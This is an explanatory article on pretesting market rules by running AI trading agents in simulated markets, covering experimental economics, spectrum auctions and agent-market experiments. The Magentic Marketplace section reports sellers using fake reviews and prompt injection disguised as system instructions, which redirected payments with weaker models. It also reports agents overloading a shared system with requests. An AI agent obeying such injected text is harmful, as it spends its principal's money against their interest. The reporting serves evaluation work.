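# Pretesting rules for agent economies by simulating the agents themselves

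## What does it mean to pretest a rule on the agents that will live under it?

Pretesting a market rule means trying it in simulation before it takes effect. Economists have done this since about 1980 in small laboratory markets where people, often students, play the buyers and sellers. Companies are now building AI agents that search for products, bargain over prices and place orders for their users. A designer with access to these agents can also run copies of them in a closed environment and watch them trade under one rule, then under another. The traders in the trial can be the same programs that will later trade in the real market.

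Here, an *agent* is a language model together with its instructions and the software that lets it act for a person or firm, called the *principal*. For example, a shopping assistant looking for a used bicycle is an agent, and the cyclist who wants the bicycle is its principal. The software around the model is called the *scaffold*, and it includes tools such as a search for listings, the memory that stores earlier offers and the loop that calls the model again after each reply. A *rule*, or *institution*, determines who may act, what they may say or see, in what order, and how actions become outcomes. "Each seller posts one price and keeps it for a day" is a rule. An *agent economy* is any setting in which AI agents trade, bargain or share resources with one another.

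Surplus and efficiency measure how well a market does. Suppose the cyclist values the bicycle at $200 and its owner would accept as little as $120. A sale creates a *surplus*, or total gain from trade, of $80, and the price determines how they split it. *Efficiency* is the share of the largest possible surplus that the market realises. If another buyer values the same bicycle at $220 and the cyclist still gets it, the market has realised $80 out of a possible $100, an efficiency of 80 percent.

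### Paying people to play traders

Efficiency is hard to measure in an ordinary market because only buyers know what they would have paid. An experimenter can get around this by assigning the preferences, an approach Vernon Smith (1976) named induced value theory in *Experimental economics*. Each buyer receives a card showing a private value, which the experimenter promises to pay for a unit of some abstract good, and keeps the difference between that value and the price. Each seller receives a cost and keeps the difference between the price and that cost. As long as people prefer more money to less, these amounts determine what a trade is worth to them.

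Guala (2007), in *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics*, gives an example with sixty traders, each of whom can buy or sell one unit. Ten sellers have a cost of 30 tokens and twenty a cost of 10; ten buyers have a value of 35 tokens and twenty a value of 15. The surplus is largest when the twenty low-cost sellers trade with all ten of the 35-token buyers and ten of the 15-token buyers, which gives 10 × 25 + 10 × 5 = 300 tokens. If the 35-token buyers instead trade with the high-cost sellers, and the 15-token buyers with the low-cost ones, thirty units are sold instead of twenty, but the surplus is only 30 × 5 = 150 tokens. An observer who didn't know the costs and values would see a busy market, but the experimenter, who assigned them, can calculate that its efficiency is 50 percent. The experimenter can then assign the same costs and values under a different rule to test whether it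 does better.

Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, warns that people in experiments also respond to the effort involved and to motives of their own. Trading is tiresome, so experimenters usually pay a small commission on each trade (5 cents in Smith's own markets). People may also envy or pity one another, so each learns only their own payoffs. In two of Smith's experiments, one with 27 Stanford undergraduates and one with 47 schoolteachers, buyers' values rose from period to period. The theory under test implied that prices would always lag below the market-clearing level. Prices were mostly at or below that level in the early periods, then overshot it once traders expected increases. Both groups showed this pattern, which is some evidence that it did not depend on who took part.

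Smith relied on a precept called parallelism, which holds that what experimenters have established in the laboratory also applies outside it under similar conditions. Smith added that only observation in different environments can settle whether a given behaviour is that robust.

### The spectrum auctions

The method's best-known use in policy began in 1993, when the US Congress directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction radio licences. The main difficulty was that licences can be worth more together than apart. *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) describes a bidder who values licences A and B at $100 million each if it wins both, but at $50 million each if it wins only one. If it bids $80 million for each, it may win only one and overpay by $30 million. The FCC adopted a design from the economists Preston McAfee, Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson in which bidding on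 all licences runs at the same time and stays open until nobody wants to bid higher on any of them. Under an activity rule, bidders who did not keep bidding could bid on fewer licences later, which stopped firms from waiting until the end to bid.

Charles Plott (1997), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, describes experiments at several stages of the FCC spectrum auctions, from comparing broad rules to developing the software and running the first auctions in 1994. The experiments began after the government had settled whether to hold an auction, what to sell and when. By then, Plott recounts, firms and their consultants were promoting whichever rules suited them. Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1997), in *Experiments Testing Multiobject Allocation Mechanisms*, ran more than 130 laboratory auctions to compare the FCC's design with one that sold items in sequence and one that accepted bids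 on combinations. The FCC's design was highly efficient in simple environments, which were meant to check only for minimum competence. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Economics and the success of the spectrum auctions*, Caltech students also helped test the auction software. They first played firms with assigned valuations, then took part again solely to find ways to manipulate the auction.

Congress later called for an evaluation of whether firms should be able to bid on packages of licences, as Banks, Olson and colleagues report. In one experiment Roth describes, the existing design became less efficient as the extra value of holding licences together grew, while a package auction's efficiency hardly changed. The package auction took many more rounds, however. Nobody had field data on package auctions of this kind, or knew how much extra value the real licences had when held together,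 so Roth treats such experiments as "proof of concept". They showed that package bidding could capture gains that item-by-item bidding missed. Bidders and their advisers still disagreed about how large those gains would be for the actual licences.

Students in laboratory experiments reproduced much of what people do under an unfamiliar rule, including many of the ways they exploit it. Bidders in early FCC auctions used jump bidding (raising a price by far more than necessary), retaliatory bids and "parking" (keeping up their activity by bidding on licences they did not really want). The experimental economists David Porter and Vernon Smith observed that these tactics may have surprised the FCC but had appeared many times in the laboratory, according to the summary of their assessment in Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*.

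Students in laboratory auctions were poor substitutes for the firms that bid in real ones. The experimenter invents the students' values, while telecom companies had to estimate their own for services that barely existed, and Guala notes that they had game theorists advising them. A session with modest cash payments also couldn't reproduce the bankruptcies that Roth describes, in which all the major bidders in one auction defaulted after the FCC had let winners pay in instalments. Bids were also harder to keep private than in a laboratory. Guala reports that bidders in one early auction pretended to place bids to hide who held the high bid, but the printed confirmations gave them away because staff folded them differently for real bids.

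Caltech Magazine's *The Science of Economics* (2015) describes a similar experience Plott had with an auction of Vietnamese rubber for the United Nations. Laboratory trials led Plott to retain losing bids, because a later bid might combine with them to win, and to add two clocks that ended the auction when bidding stalled. The live auction worked, but for the first few minutes Plott watched a single bidder enter bids and wondered whether anyone else would come.

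### Language models in place of people

Experiments with human subjects are slow and expensive, so Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed using language models as a cheaper stand-in for a first look. They call the simulated subject *homo silicus*, after the *homo economicus* of economic theory. The researcher describes a situation to the model, perhaps with a persona ("You are a libertarian"), and records its choice. The idea is somewhat plausible because the models learned from vast amounts of text in which people argue about prices, wages and bargains, and from the social science literature.

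One test repeats a 1986 survey about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82 percent of the human respondents called this unfair or very unfair. GPT-4 always did too when given left-leaning personas, but was more tolerant when given conservative or libertarian ones. The apparent agreement is hard to judge because the original study recorded little about its respondents, so nobody can say which mix of personas should match them.

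Horton and colleagues came closer to a trial of a rule when they had 43 models choose between two applicants for a dishwashing job, with and without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum wage shifted hiring towards the more experienced applicant, the same direction Horton had found in a field experiment with human employers. The shift was roughly one month of additional experience when the prompt gave no typical wage for the job, and three months when it did.

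All of these results are meant to be about people, so they are useful only to the extent that the models resemble people. Horton and colleagues accept this. They use human data as the ground truth, want simulated results confirmed with human subjects, and treat the study of the models' own behaviour as a separate project. The resemblance varies between models. When they tested for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whichever option is already in place, some models showed it strongly and others barely at all. A model may also have memorised the study it seems to reproduce.

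They also discuss a language model that other researchers trained on New York taxi rides. It predicted routes accurately, but the street map implied by its predictions omitted real streets and included imaginary ones, and its accuracy dropped when routes included detours. A new market rule is like a detour because it puts people in a situation that may be rare in the training text. Horton and colleagues reply that a flawed model can still help generate hypotheses, much as economic theory does. That seems fair for exploration, but it gives little support for putting a rule into force.

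### Agents in place of themselves

This doubt is much weaker when the future participants are AI agents. If a shop plans to have a particular model set its prices, a designer can run the trial with the same model and instructions. If the model accepts the first offer it receives, that is a finding about the future market, whereas in a simulation of human shopkeepers it would be an error to correct. Researchers have begun to build such trials. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, for example, is a simulated market in which agents buy and sell for customers and businesses.

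Assigning values also works differently with agents. A student has wants of their own, which the experimenter's money must outweigh. An agent receives its spending limit as a line of text from its principal, in the trial just as in the market. Whether it then pursues its principal's interest is a separate question, which a trial can measure. A designer can also restart the same agents with empty memories, change a single rule and compare the results, whereas a student who has sat through one auction brings that experience to the next.

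Still, the agents in the market may differ from those in the trial. Providers replace their models, firms write instructions that no designer has seen, and some agents may come from companies that the trial left out.

Such a trial would take place in what *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, September 2025) calls a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. The paper classifies these economies by whether people built them deliberately or they emerged as agents spread, and by how much events inside and outside can affect each other. A *permeable* agent economy trades freely with the human one, while an *impermeable* one is sealed off from it.

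In one of their examples, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency that can be spent on later requests. If nobody can exchange that currency for ordinary money, a collapse in its value mostly affects the agents. If exchange is easy, the collapse can spread to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden fall in the stock market. They expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people deliberately intervene. They also suggest that higher-risk sectors may need agents that have first been tested in an impermeable sandbox.

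The kind of pretest they suggest takes place in a deliberately designed, nearly sealed economy, while the rule will probably have to work in a permeable one that nobody designed as a whole. The seal makes the trial safe and repeatable, but it also shuts out real money, impatient customers and competitors with agents of their own. Tomašev and colleagues note that a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless as an economy. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for test environments that help establish under which deployment conditions people should and should not trust conclusions from simulation. Smith's precept required similar conditions in the laboratory and the field. For AI agents, someone has to work out which conditions must be similar for a sandbox result to hold outside it.

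## How is a rule tested on AI agents, and what must hold for the result to carry over?

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) put eight AI agents into a small market and changed only the trading rule. Chupilkin wrote for researchers who build simulated societies and did not recommend a rule for any real market, but the experiment has all the parts of a pretest and is small enough to check by hand.

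### One market, five rules

Four of the agents are buyers, who value one unit of an unnamed good at 100, 90, 70 and 50. The other four are sellers, whose costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent can trade at most one unit per period, and profits are calculated as in the laboratory markets with people.

Pairing the highest value with the lowest cost, and so on down both lists, gives the largest possible surplus. The first three pairs gain 100 − 30 = 70, 90 − 45 = 45 and 70 − 65 = 5. The last pair would lose 35, so the maximum is 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, from three trades. These three buyers and three sellers can be matched in any order, because the total surplus is always the sum of their values minus the sum of their costs, 260 − 140.

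A single price brings about exactly these trades if it lies between 65 and 70. Economists call such a price competitive. Below 65, the seller with a cost of 65 drops out, and above 70, the buyer with a value of 70 does. The buyers together would receive 65 of the 120 at a price of 65, and 50 at a price of 70, so competition would split the gains roughly equally.

None of the agents knew this. Each knew its own value or cost, the trading rule and the public history of earlier periods in its market. Chupilkin tried five rules:

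- In the *call market*, every buyer submits a sealed bid and every seller a sealed ask. A program sorts them and matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask. The price is the rounded midpoint.
- With *posted offers*, each seller names one take-it-or-leave-it price. The buyers then choose simultaneously, each accepting one seller's price or passing. If several buyers choose the same seller, only one of them gets the unit.
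- With *posted bids*, the buyers name the prices and the sellers choose.
- In the *continuous double auction*, agents arrive one at a time in random order, once per period. An agent that arrives can accept the best standing offer from the other side, post an offer of its own, or pass.
- In *bilateral bargaining*, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random. Both name one price, and they trade if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's.

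A *run* is one complete play of a simulated market, which lasts five periods here. Chupilkin used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all eight agents in a run using the same model. Ten runs for each of the four models under each of the five rules give 4 × 5 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 observations, one per period. Only the 200 runs are independent, because agents see what happened earlier in their own market and an odd price in the first period can affect the other four. Chupilkin calculates the margins of error accordingly.

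### What the rules did to efficiency and to prices

The call market realised an average of 88.6 percent of the possible surplus across the four models, compared with 71.5 percent for the continuous double auction, 66.5 for posted offers, 66.2 for posted bids and 56.4 for bilateral bargaining. Values, costs and general instructions were the same throughout, so the differences come from the rules and how the models handled them.

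The call market does well partly because agents can hold out for a better price without losing much of the total gain from trade, as long as their bids and asks stay in roughly the right order. Suppose every buyer bids 10 below its value and every seller asks 10 above its cost. The bids are then 90, 80, 60 and 40, and the asks are 40, 55, 75 and 95. The program still matches the first two pairs and loses only the trade worth 5, so efficiency is 115 out of 120, or 96 percent.

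The double auction produced almost as many trades as the call market, 2.42 per period against 2.55, but considerably less surplus. Missing trades can't explain the whole loss, because even if they had all been in periods when nobody traded, 2.42 efficient trades per period would have yielded about 81 percent of the maximum surplus. Some of the loss must come from the wrong agents trading. For example, the buyer with a value of 50 may take the unit that costs 30, leaving the buyer with a value of 100 to find a more expensive one.

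With posted offers and posted bids, the agents made only about one and a half trades per period. They rarely failed to trade at all, but they missed too many good trades. One likely reason is crowding. If all the buyers pick the cheapest seller, one of them gets the unit and the others don't get a second try.

Bilateral bargaining had the prices closest to the competitive range, so judged by prices alone, it would have looked like the best of the five. But it also had many periods with no trade. Random pairing alone loses some of the possible surplus. Even if every agent named its true value or cost, the average surplus over all possible pairings would be 101.25, or 84 percent of the maximum. The agents realised 56 percent, so most of the shortfall came from pairs who could have traded profitably but named prices that didn't meet.

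The rules also divided the gains differently. Buyers received 83.7 percent of the realised surplus when sellers named the price (posted offers) but only 14.3 percent when buyers named it (posted bids), so naming the price was a disadvantage. Chupilkin attributes this to agents often posting prices attractive enough for the other side to accept, and so giving away most of the gain. Sellers received somewhat more than buyers in the call market and the double auction, and bargaining split the surplus about equally.

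Human traders tend to show the opposite pattern. In *A Comparison of Posted-Offer and Double-Auction Pricing Institutions*, Ketcham, Smith and Williams (1984) found that prices tended to be higher and efficiency lower with posted offers than in a double auction. Smith reports that posted bids favour buyers because they help buyers jointly keep bids low. A designer who relied on these results would have been right, on average, that posted offers are less efficient than a double auction, but wrong about which side they favour. Some of the contrast may come from details of the rules, such as Chupilkin's requirement that everyone choose simultaneously.

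A higher total need not make everyone better off. Buyers received roughly 67 of the possible 120 under posted offers, but less than half of about 106 in the call market. If buyers could choose the rule, they would have reason to vote for posted offers, even though that rule is less efficient.

### The same rules with different models

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives efficiency in percent, and each entry for a single model rests on ten runs.

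| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

Gemini realised the whole surplus in the call market but only 35.2 percent in the double auction, its worst result. Claude Sonnet did best in the double auction, at 81.4 percent, and reached only 63.8 percent in the call market. A designer would therefore reject the double auction after testing only Gemini, but adopt it after testing only Claude Sonnet. Gemini was far better than the others at bargaining, where its 81.0 percent was close to the 84 percent that perfectly frank agents would average.

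The five rules form ten pairs. All four models give the same order in only three of them, where the call market is more efficient than posted offers, posted bids and bargaining. In each of the other seven, one model's result differs from that of the other three. That model is Gemini in five pairs, Claude Sonnet for the call market and the double auction, and GPT-5 for posted offers and posted bids. Only GPT-5 mini's results rank the rules in the same order as the "All four" column.

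An average can depend heavily on which models are included. The call market leads the double auction by an average of 17 points across the four models, but by only about one point without Gemini.

### What a designer can do with agents that is hard to do with people

Experiments of this kind have advantages over those with human traders. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), a paper on methods for testing agents that act for identifiable people and firms, lists several: experimenters can reset a market, fork it, fix its random seeds and repeat runs inexpensively. Forking a market means copying it partway through, including the agents' memories, and letting the copies continue separately. After three periods of posted offers, for example, a designer could keep one copy as it is and switch the other to a call market.

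A random seed is a number that fixes a program's chance decisions. Chupilkin used fixed seeds to set the order of arrival, pair buyers with sellers and break ties, so others can repeat these steps exactly. But Chupilkin warns that the models' replies, and therefore the results, may differ in a rerun if a provider has changed the model or the systems that serve it. Repeating a run exactly therefore requires either the stored replies or a frozen copy of the model.

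Comparisons between rules also become more precise. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) used a language model to imitate the customers in 67 past marketing tests, in which a large online shop had shown two versions of an advertisement to different groups. Each simulated customer could see both versions, without remembering one when it saw the other. This removed chance differences between the groups and reduced the standard errors by a factor of about 2.4. An experimenter would need almost six times as many participants to get the same improvement.

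Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that an additional run takes seconds and costs cents. A designer who doubts a result from ten runs can easily do a hundred more, but can also easily try many versions of an experiment and report only the one with a welcome result. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to publish their plans before they collect data.

Finally, a designer can read every message. Chupilkin's software treated a reply it could not interpret as a pass, so in the results an agent that wrote its bid in the wrong format looks the same as one that declined to trade. A designer can tell them apart by reading the stored text. The difference matters for a forecast because better software would fix the formatting error but not the reluctance to trade. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally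 that an agent's steps can be informative about its future performance even when its score is not.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a larger double auction. Markets in which every trader was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 realised only 36 to 67 percent of the surplus, depending on the round. The order records show that this happened because the agents improved their offers one cent at a time, and the round often ended before buyers' and sellers' offers met. A designer who knows this can try a longer round or a larger minimum step, but would have no reason to choose those changes from the surplus figure alone.

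An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its orders. Struski and colleagues could read the reasoning only for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the vocabulary shifted from strategy to urgency when the model decided to trade. They treat this shift as suggestive, since the text may not reflect the computation behind the decision.

### When is the population in the test the real one?

Extra runs reduce only one of the two kinds of simulation error that Hut and Masoero distinguish. *Subsampling error* arises because the experimenter simulates only some of the participants, and it shrinks as more are simulated. *Approximation error* arises because simulated participants don't behave quite like the real ones, and it would remain even if the experimenter simulated all of them. It can be large when a language model stands in for human shoppers. In the 67 marketing tests, the simulated customers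 reacted to a change of advertisement much more strongly than the real ones had.

Pretesting a rule on AI agents is attractive because the approximation error might be zero. The argument is that the agents in the test are copies of those that will trade in the market, and a copy in the same situation behaves like the original, apart from chance. The test would therefore measure the behaviour of the real *population*, meaning all the agents that take part, with their models, instructions and scaffolds and the people they act for.

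How much this proves depends on what "copies" and "the same situation" cover. Let *Y* be the average outcome over many runs, for instance efficiency. In the test,

Y_test(r) = F(r, m, s, b, p, e)

where *r* is the rule, *m* the models, *s* the agents' instructions and scaffolds, *b* what the agents believe about the stakes, *p* the mix of agents and *e* the economic setting, such as the number of traders and their values and costs. In the market that the designer cares about,

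Y_market(r) = F(r, m′, s′, b′, p′(r), e′)

The marks mean that each condition may differ from its counterpart in the test. The mix is written p′(r) because the rule may affect who takes part. *External validity* is the degree to which a test result holds in the setting it is meant to inform. Here it depends on how close the two lists of conditions are and how sensitive *F* is to the differences between them.

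*The models are the same (m′ = m).* This condition is harder to check than it looks. Chupilkin recorded each model's identifier, and the one for Claude Sonnet includes a date. But Vaccaro notes that providers may change how a model behaves without changing its name. A market may also outlast the models in the test.

*The instructions and the scaffold are the same (s′ = s).* Chupilkin's agents worked from short prompts and returned a price in a fixed format. A commercial shopping agent might also have a search tool, notes on its user's tastes and a page of instructions from the company that sells it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists friction between model, scaffold and environment as a common threat to external validity. Some providers tune their models to their own closed scaffolds, so a model that fails in a researcher's software may work well in the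 provider's product.

A scaffold can also hide failures. Chupilkin's software lowered any bid above the buyer's value to that value and raised any ask below the seller's cost to that cost, so no agent could trade at a loss, however badly it reasoned. If the real market has no such guard, the test will miss an error that could cost people money. Struski and colleagues, by contrast, let their agents trade at a loss.

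*The agents have the same beliefs about the stakes (b′ = b).* Chupilkin's agents were not paid, unlike the people in Smith's experiments, and their shared instructions described a repeated experimental market. An agent about to spend its user's savings is given a different description. If models act on such cues, two identical copies can behave differently in the test and in real use, and this difference would not show up in the list of models and scaffolds.

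*The mix of agents is the same (p′ = p).* Each of Chupilkin's markets contained a single model, so a GPT-5 buyer never met a Gemini seller. The 71.5 percent for the double auction is an average over four separate markets, and a market where the four models trade with one another could do better or worse than any of them. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* holds that, without further evidence, a result with one stand-in participant supports conclusions about that participant only.

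*The rule leaves the population unchanged (p′(r) = p for every rule).* Chupilkin's results give a reason to doubt this assumption. Under posted offers, sellers received about 16 percent of the surplus. Firms that saw such returns would probably tell their agents to post higher prices, switch to a different model or sell elsewhere. The population would then differ from the one tested, and the low prices that caused the change might disappear. A test that correctly described a rule's initial effects could therefore be wrong about the first year as a whole.

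Even if all five premises hold, they guarantee only that the agents are the same, so the economic setting must also be similar. In Chupilkin's call market, efficiency was 96 percent even though agents bid 10 below value and asked 10 above cost, because the first two trades were worth 70 and 45. If every buyer instead valued the unit at 80 and every seller had a cost of 70, the same habit would produce bids of 70 and asks of 80, nobody would trade, and efficiency would be zero. Chupilkin used one set of values and costs, and says that the figures are not stable properties of language models in general.

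Size and complexity also matter. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which describes Microsoft's simulated market, reports that performance gaps between models widened as the market became more complex. Adding realistic detail to a test helps only up to a point. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that a richer simulation can look more like real systems in general but be harder to calibrate to any particular one. A designer can add delivery times, reviews and refunds to the eight-agent market, but each addition needs numbers, and those numbers are partly guesses if the market doesn't exist yet.

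The argument from identical agents is valid, then, but its premises are hard to meet, and some are bound to fail to some degree. A test can still be useful when a premise fails, but how useful depends on what the designer wants to learn from it.

### Levels, signs and rankings

A designer might want to predict a level, a sign or a ranking. A *level* is the outcome under one rule, such as "the call market will realise 88.6 percent of the surplus". The *sign* of an effect is the direction in which the outcome moves when one rule replaces another, for example "efficiency will be higher with a call market than with posted offers". A *ranking* orders all the candidate rules, so it is correct only if the sign is correct for every pair.

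These predictions serve different decisions. A regulator who will approve a market only if it realises at least 80 percent of the surplus needs a prediction of the level. A platform choosing between two equally expensive rules needs to know only which one does better (the sign of the difference). If one rule is more expensive to run, the platform also needs to know roughly how large the difference is.

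A ranking can survive errors that ruin a level. Call the error for a rule e(r), the market outcome minus the test outcome. For two rules A and B,

Y_market(A) − Y_market(B) = [Y_test(A) − Y_test(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

An error that affects both rules equally cancels out when they are compared. Suppose the deployed agents are clumsier than those in the test and lose 30 points of efficiency under every rule. The call market then realises 58.6 percent instead of 88.6, and posted offers 36.5 instead of 66.5. The test greatly overestimated both levels, but the call market still leads by 22.1 points. The losses don't have to be equal for the ranking to hold. It reverses only if the call market loses over 22.1 points more than posted offers do.

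Chupilkin's table shows roughly what would happen if a designer tested the rules on GPT-5 and the market then used GPT-5 mini. Efficiency falls under every rule, by 2.7 points for bargaining and up to 17.8 for posted bids. But the call market still ranks first, the double auction second and bargaining last. Only posted bids and posted offers swap places, and their 0.2-point gap with GPT-5 mini is far too small to be meaningful after ten runs.

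The table also shows a case where the ranking changes. If the market uses Gemini instead of GPT-5, efficiency rises by 1.8 points in the call market and by 23.9 in bargaining, but falls by 53.9 in the double auction. The double auction and bargaining swap second and last place. The errors no longer cancel because the change of model affects each rule differently. A designer concerned about a difference between the test and the market should therefore ask whether it would affect some rules much more than others. A general decline in skill may do little harm to the ranking, but a weakness in timing could hurt the double auction while barely affecting the call market, where everyone submits a single sealed price.

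Levels are the least likely of the three to carry over, partly because rules with the same name can work differently. Chupilkin tested a continuous double auction in which each agent gets one turn per period. Struski and colleagues also tested a continuous double auction, but theirs gives 11 buyers and 11 sellers up to 300 randomly assigned turns per round, so an agent can revise its offer many times. GPT-5 reached 89.1 percent efficiency in Chupilkin's market, while GPT-5.4 reached at most 67 percent in the other. GPT-5 also did better than GPT-5 mini, whereas GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini, whose markets reached between 79 and 91 percent. The models, the number of turns and the values all differed between the two experiments, so these figures don't show which difference mattered most. But they do show that a general estimate, such as 70 percent efficiency, would be a poor forecast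 for the next double auction with AI agents.

Where a decision does require a level, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests applying a safety factor, small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and large for a model of something complex. The regulator who insists on 80 percent might, for example, require 95 percent in the test. This makes the level safer to use, but the size of the factor is a matter of judgement.

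Signs are easier to predict than levels, but they are also easier to get right by luck. Hut and Masoero's simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly in about 70 percent of the marketing tests, but a rule that always predicted an improvement would have been right 57 percent of the time. The real effects were also so small that two repetitions of the same real test would agree on the direction only about 69 percent of the time, which makes the historical results an unreliable benchmark. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70 percent is not clear evidence of any predictive ability. Calibration on customers' earlier behaviour did reduce the squared error in the size of the effects, by a factor of about 77 in the 16 tests where they tried it. A simulation can thus improve greatly on magnitudes without evidence that it can pick the better advertisement. *Sign-Congruence, External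 Validity, and Replication* argues on theoretical grounds that comparisons of magnitudes and comparisons of signs correspond to different concepts of external validity, so success at one does not establish the other.

The sign of an effect can also differ between versions of the same test. Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, in 2,430 variants of one experiment on language models. The variants differed in the model, the instructions, the questions and similar details. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher who ran only one variant would not have seen that the sign could change.

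A designer can guard against this by deliberately varying the conditions and checking which differences between rules keep the same sign. Chupilkin's comparison of four models is a modest version of this check. The call market's lead over posted offers is 9.0 points with Claude Sonnet, 23.4 with GPT-5, 24.1 with GPT-5 mini and 31.8 with Gemini. The lead varies more than threefold in size, but the call market is ahead with all four models, which gives a designer some reason to expect the same with a fifth. But the choice between the call market and the double auction depends on which agents take part, unless the designer adopts a principle for weighing the models against one another, such as judging each rule by its worst result.

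## What have tests on AI agents found about market rules?

Chupilkin's agents traded an unnamed good and did little besides name prices. A shopping agent also has to find sellers, question them and decide when to stop looking, and a market's rules affect each of these steps. Other experiments have varied how agents search, whether honesty is profitable, who bears the cost of bad service and whether sellers can talk to one another.

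### Search, choice and speed

*Magentic Marketplace*, which Microsoft published in October 2025, covers a purchase from the first search to the payment. A central server runs the market, and each agent is a separate program that registers with the server and asks it which actions are available. The five actions are searching, sending a text message, proposing an order, paying and fetching new messages. Customers' agents search and pay, while businesses' agents answer and propose orders. Because agents look up the available actions, a designer can add refunds or reviews without rewriting the agents.

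The businesses are invented contractors and Mexican restaurants. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. An order that lacks any of these is worth nothing to the customer, and a complete one is worth twice the items' average price. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, and live music. A complete order is worth $22, so the customer gains $12 by paying $10 at a restaurant with music but loses $9 by paying $9 at one without it. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses. It leaves out the businesses' profits, so it isn't the same as efficiency.

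The experiment compared an ordinary search, which matched the agent's query to menu items and returned pages of ten results, with an ideal search, which gave the agent the three businesses that best suited its customer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare with the ideal search. Welfare was lower with the ordinary search, but the leading commercial models still beat a simple program that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the extras.

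Longer lists of search results left consumers worse off, even though a buyer can ignore extra options. When the ordinary search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads agents to talk to unsuitable businesses, some of which make an offer early.

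Early offers matter because the agents rarely waited for a second one. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third. The gap was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. These rates don't measure how much better a late offer would have to be to be accepted. If it would have to be much better, a restaurant would gain more by answering faster than by cutting its prices.

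A platform could respond by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together, as a call market does with bids. Nobody has tested this in Magentic Marketplace. A deadline would probably help most with the leading models, which showed little preference for any position in a list of search results. One small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third of three identical businesses 57 to 67 percent of the time, so for its users a deadline might only replace the existing bias with one toward list position.

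Rules that reward speed can also overload a market. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Magentic Marketplace also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. They invented awards and customer reviews, warned of food poisoning at competitors, or used prompt injection, inserting text that looked like a system instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more aggressive injection. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, injections often redirected every payment to the cheating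 business. A platform that tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5 might conclude that it didn't need to check what businesses wrote, which would leave customers with weaker agents unprotected.

Each condition had only five runs, and the agents could not learn from earlier purchases. A customer who got a bad meal could not avoid the restaurant next time, and a restaurant that lost every order because it was slow could not speed up.

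### Rules that reward honesty

Some markets don't use prices. Many school systems, for example, ask applicants to rank schools and then assign places by a fixed procedure. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no participant can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are applying to schools X, Y and Z, which have one place each. Ana and Ben prefer X, then Y, then Z. Cleo prefers Y, then X, then Z. School X gives priority to Ana, then Ben, then Cleo, and school Y gives priority to Ben, then Cleo, then Ana.

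Under the *Boston mechanism*, every acceptance is final. Ana and Ben apply to X, which takes Ana, and Cleo gets Y. Ben then applies to Y, but it is full, so he ends up at Z, his last choice. If he had falsely listed Y first, he would have got the place instead of Cleo, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

Under *deferred acceptance*, schools hold applicants provisionally. X holds Ana and rejects Ben, who applies to Y. Because Ben has priority there, Y drops Cleo, who then fails to get into X and goes to Z. Ben gets Y by ranking honestly, and a false ranking could not get him into X, because Ana has priority there. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for applicants, whatever the preferences and priorities.

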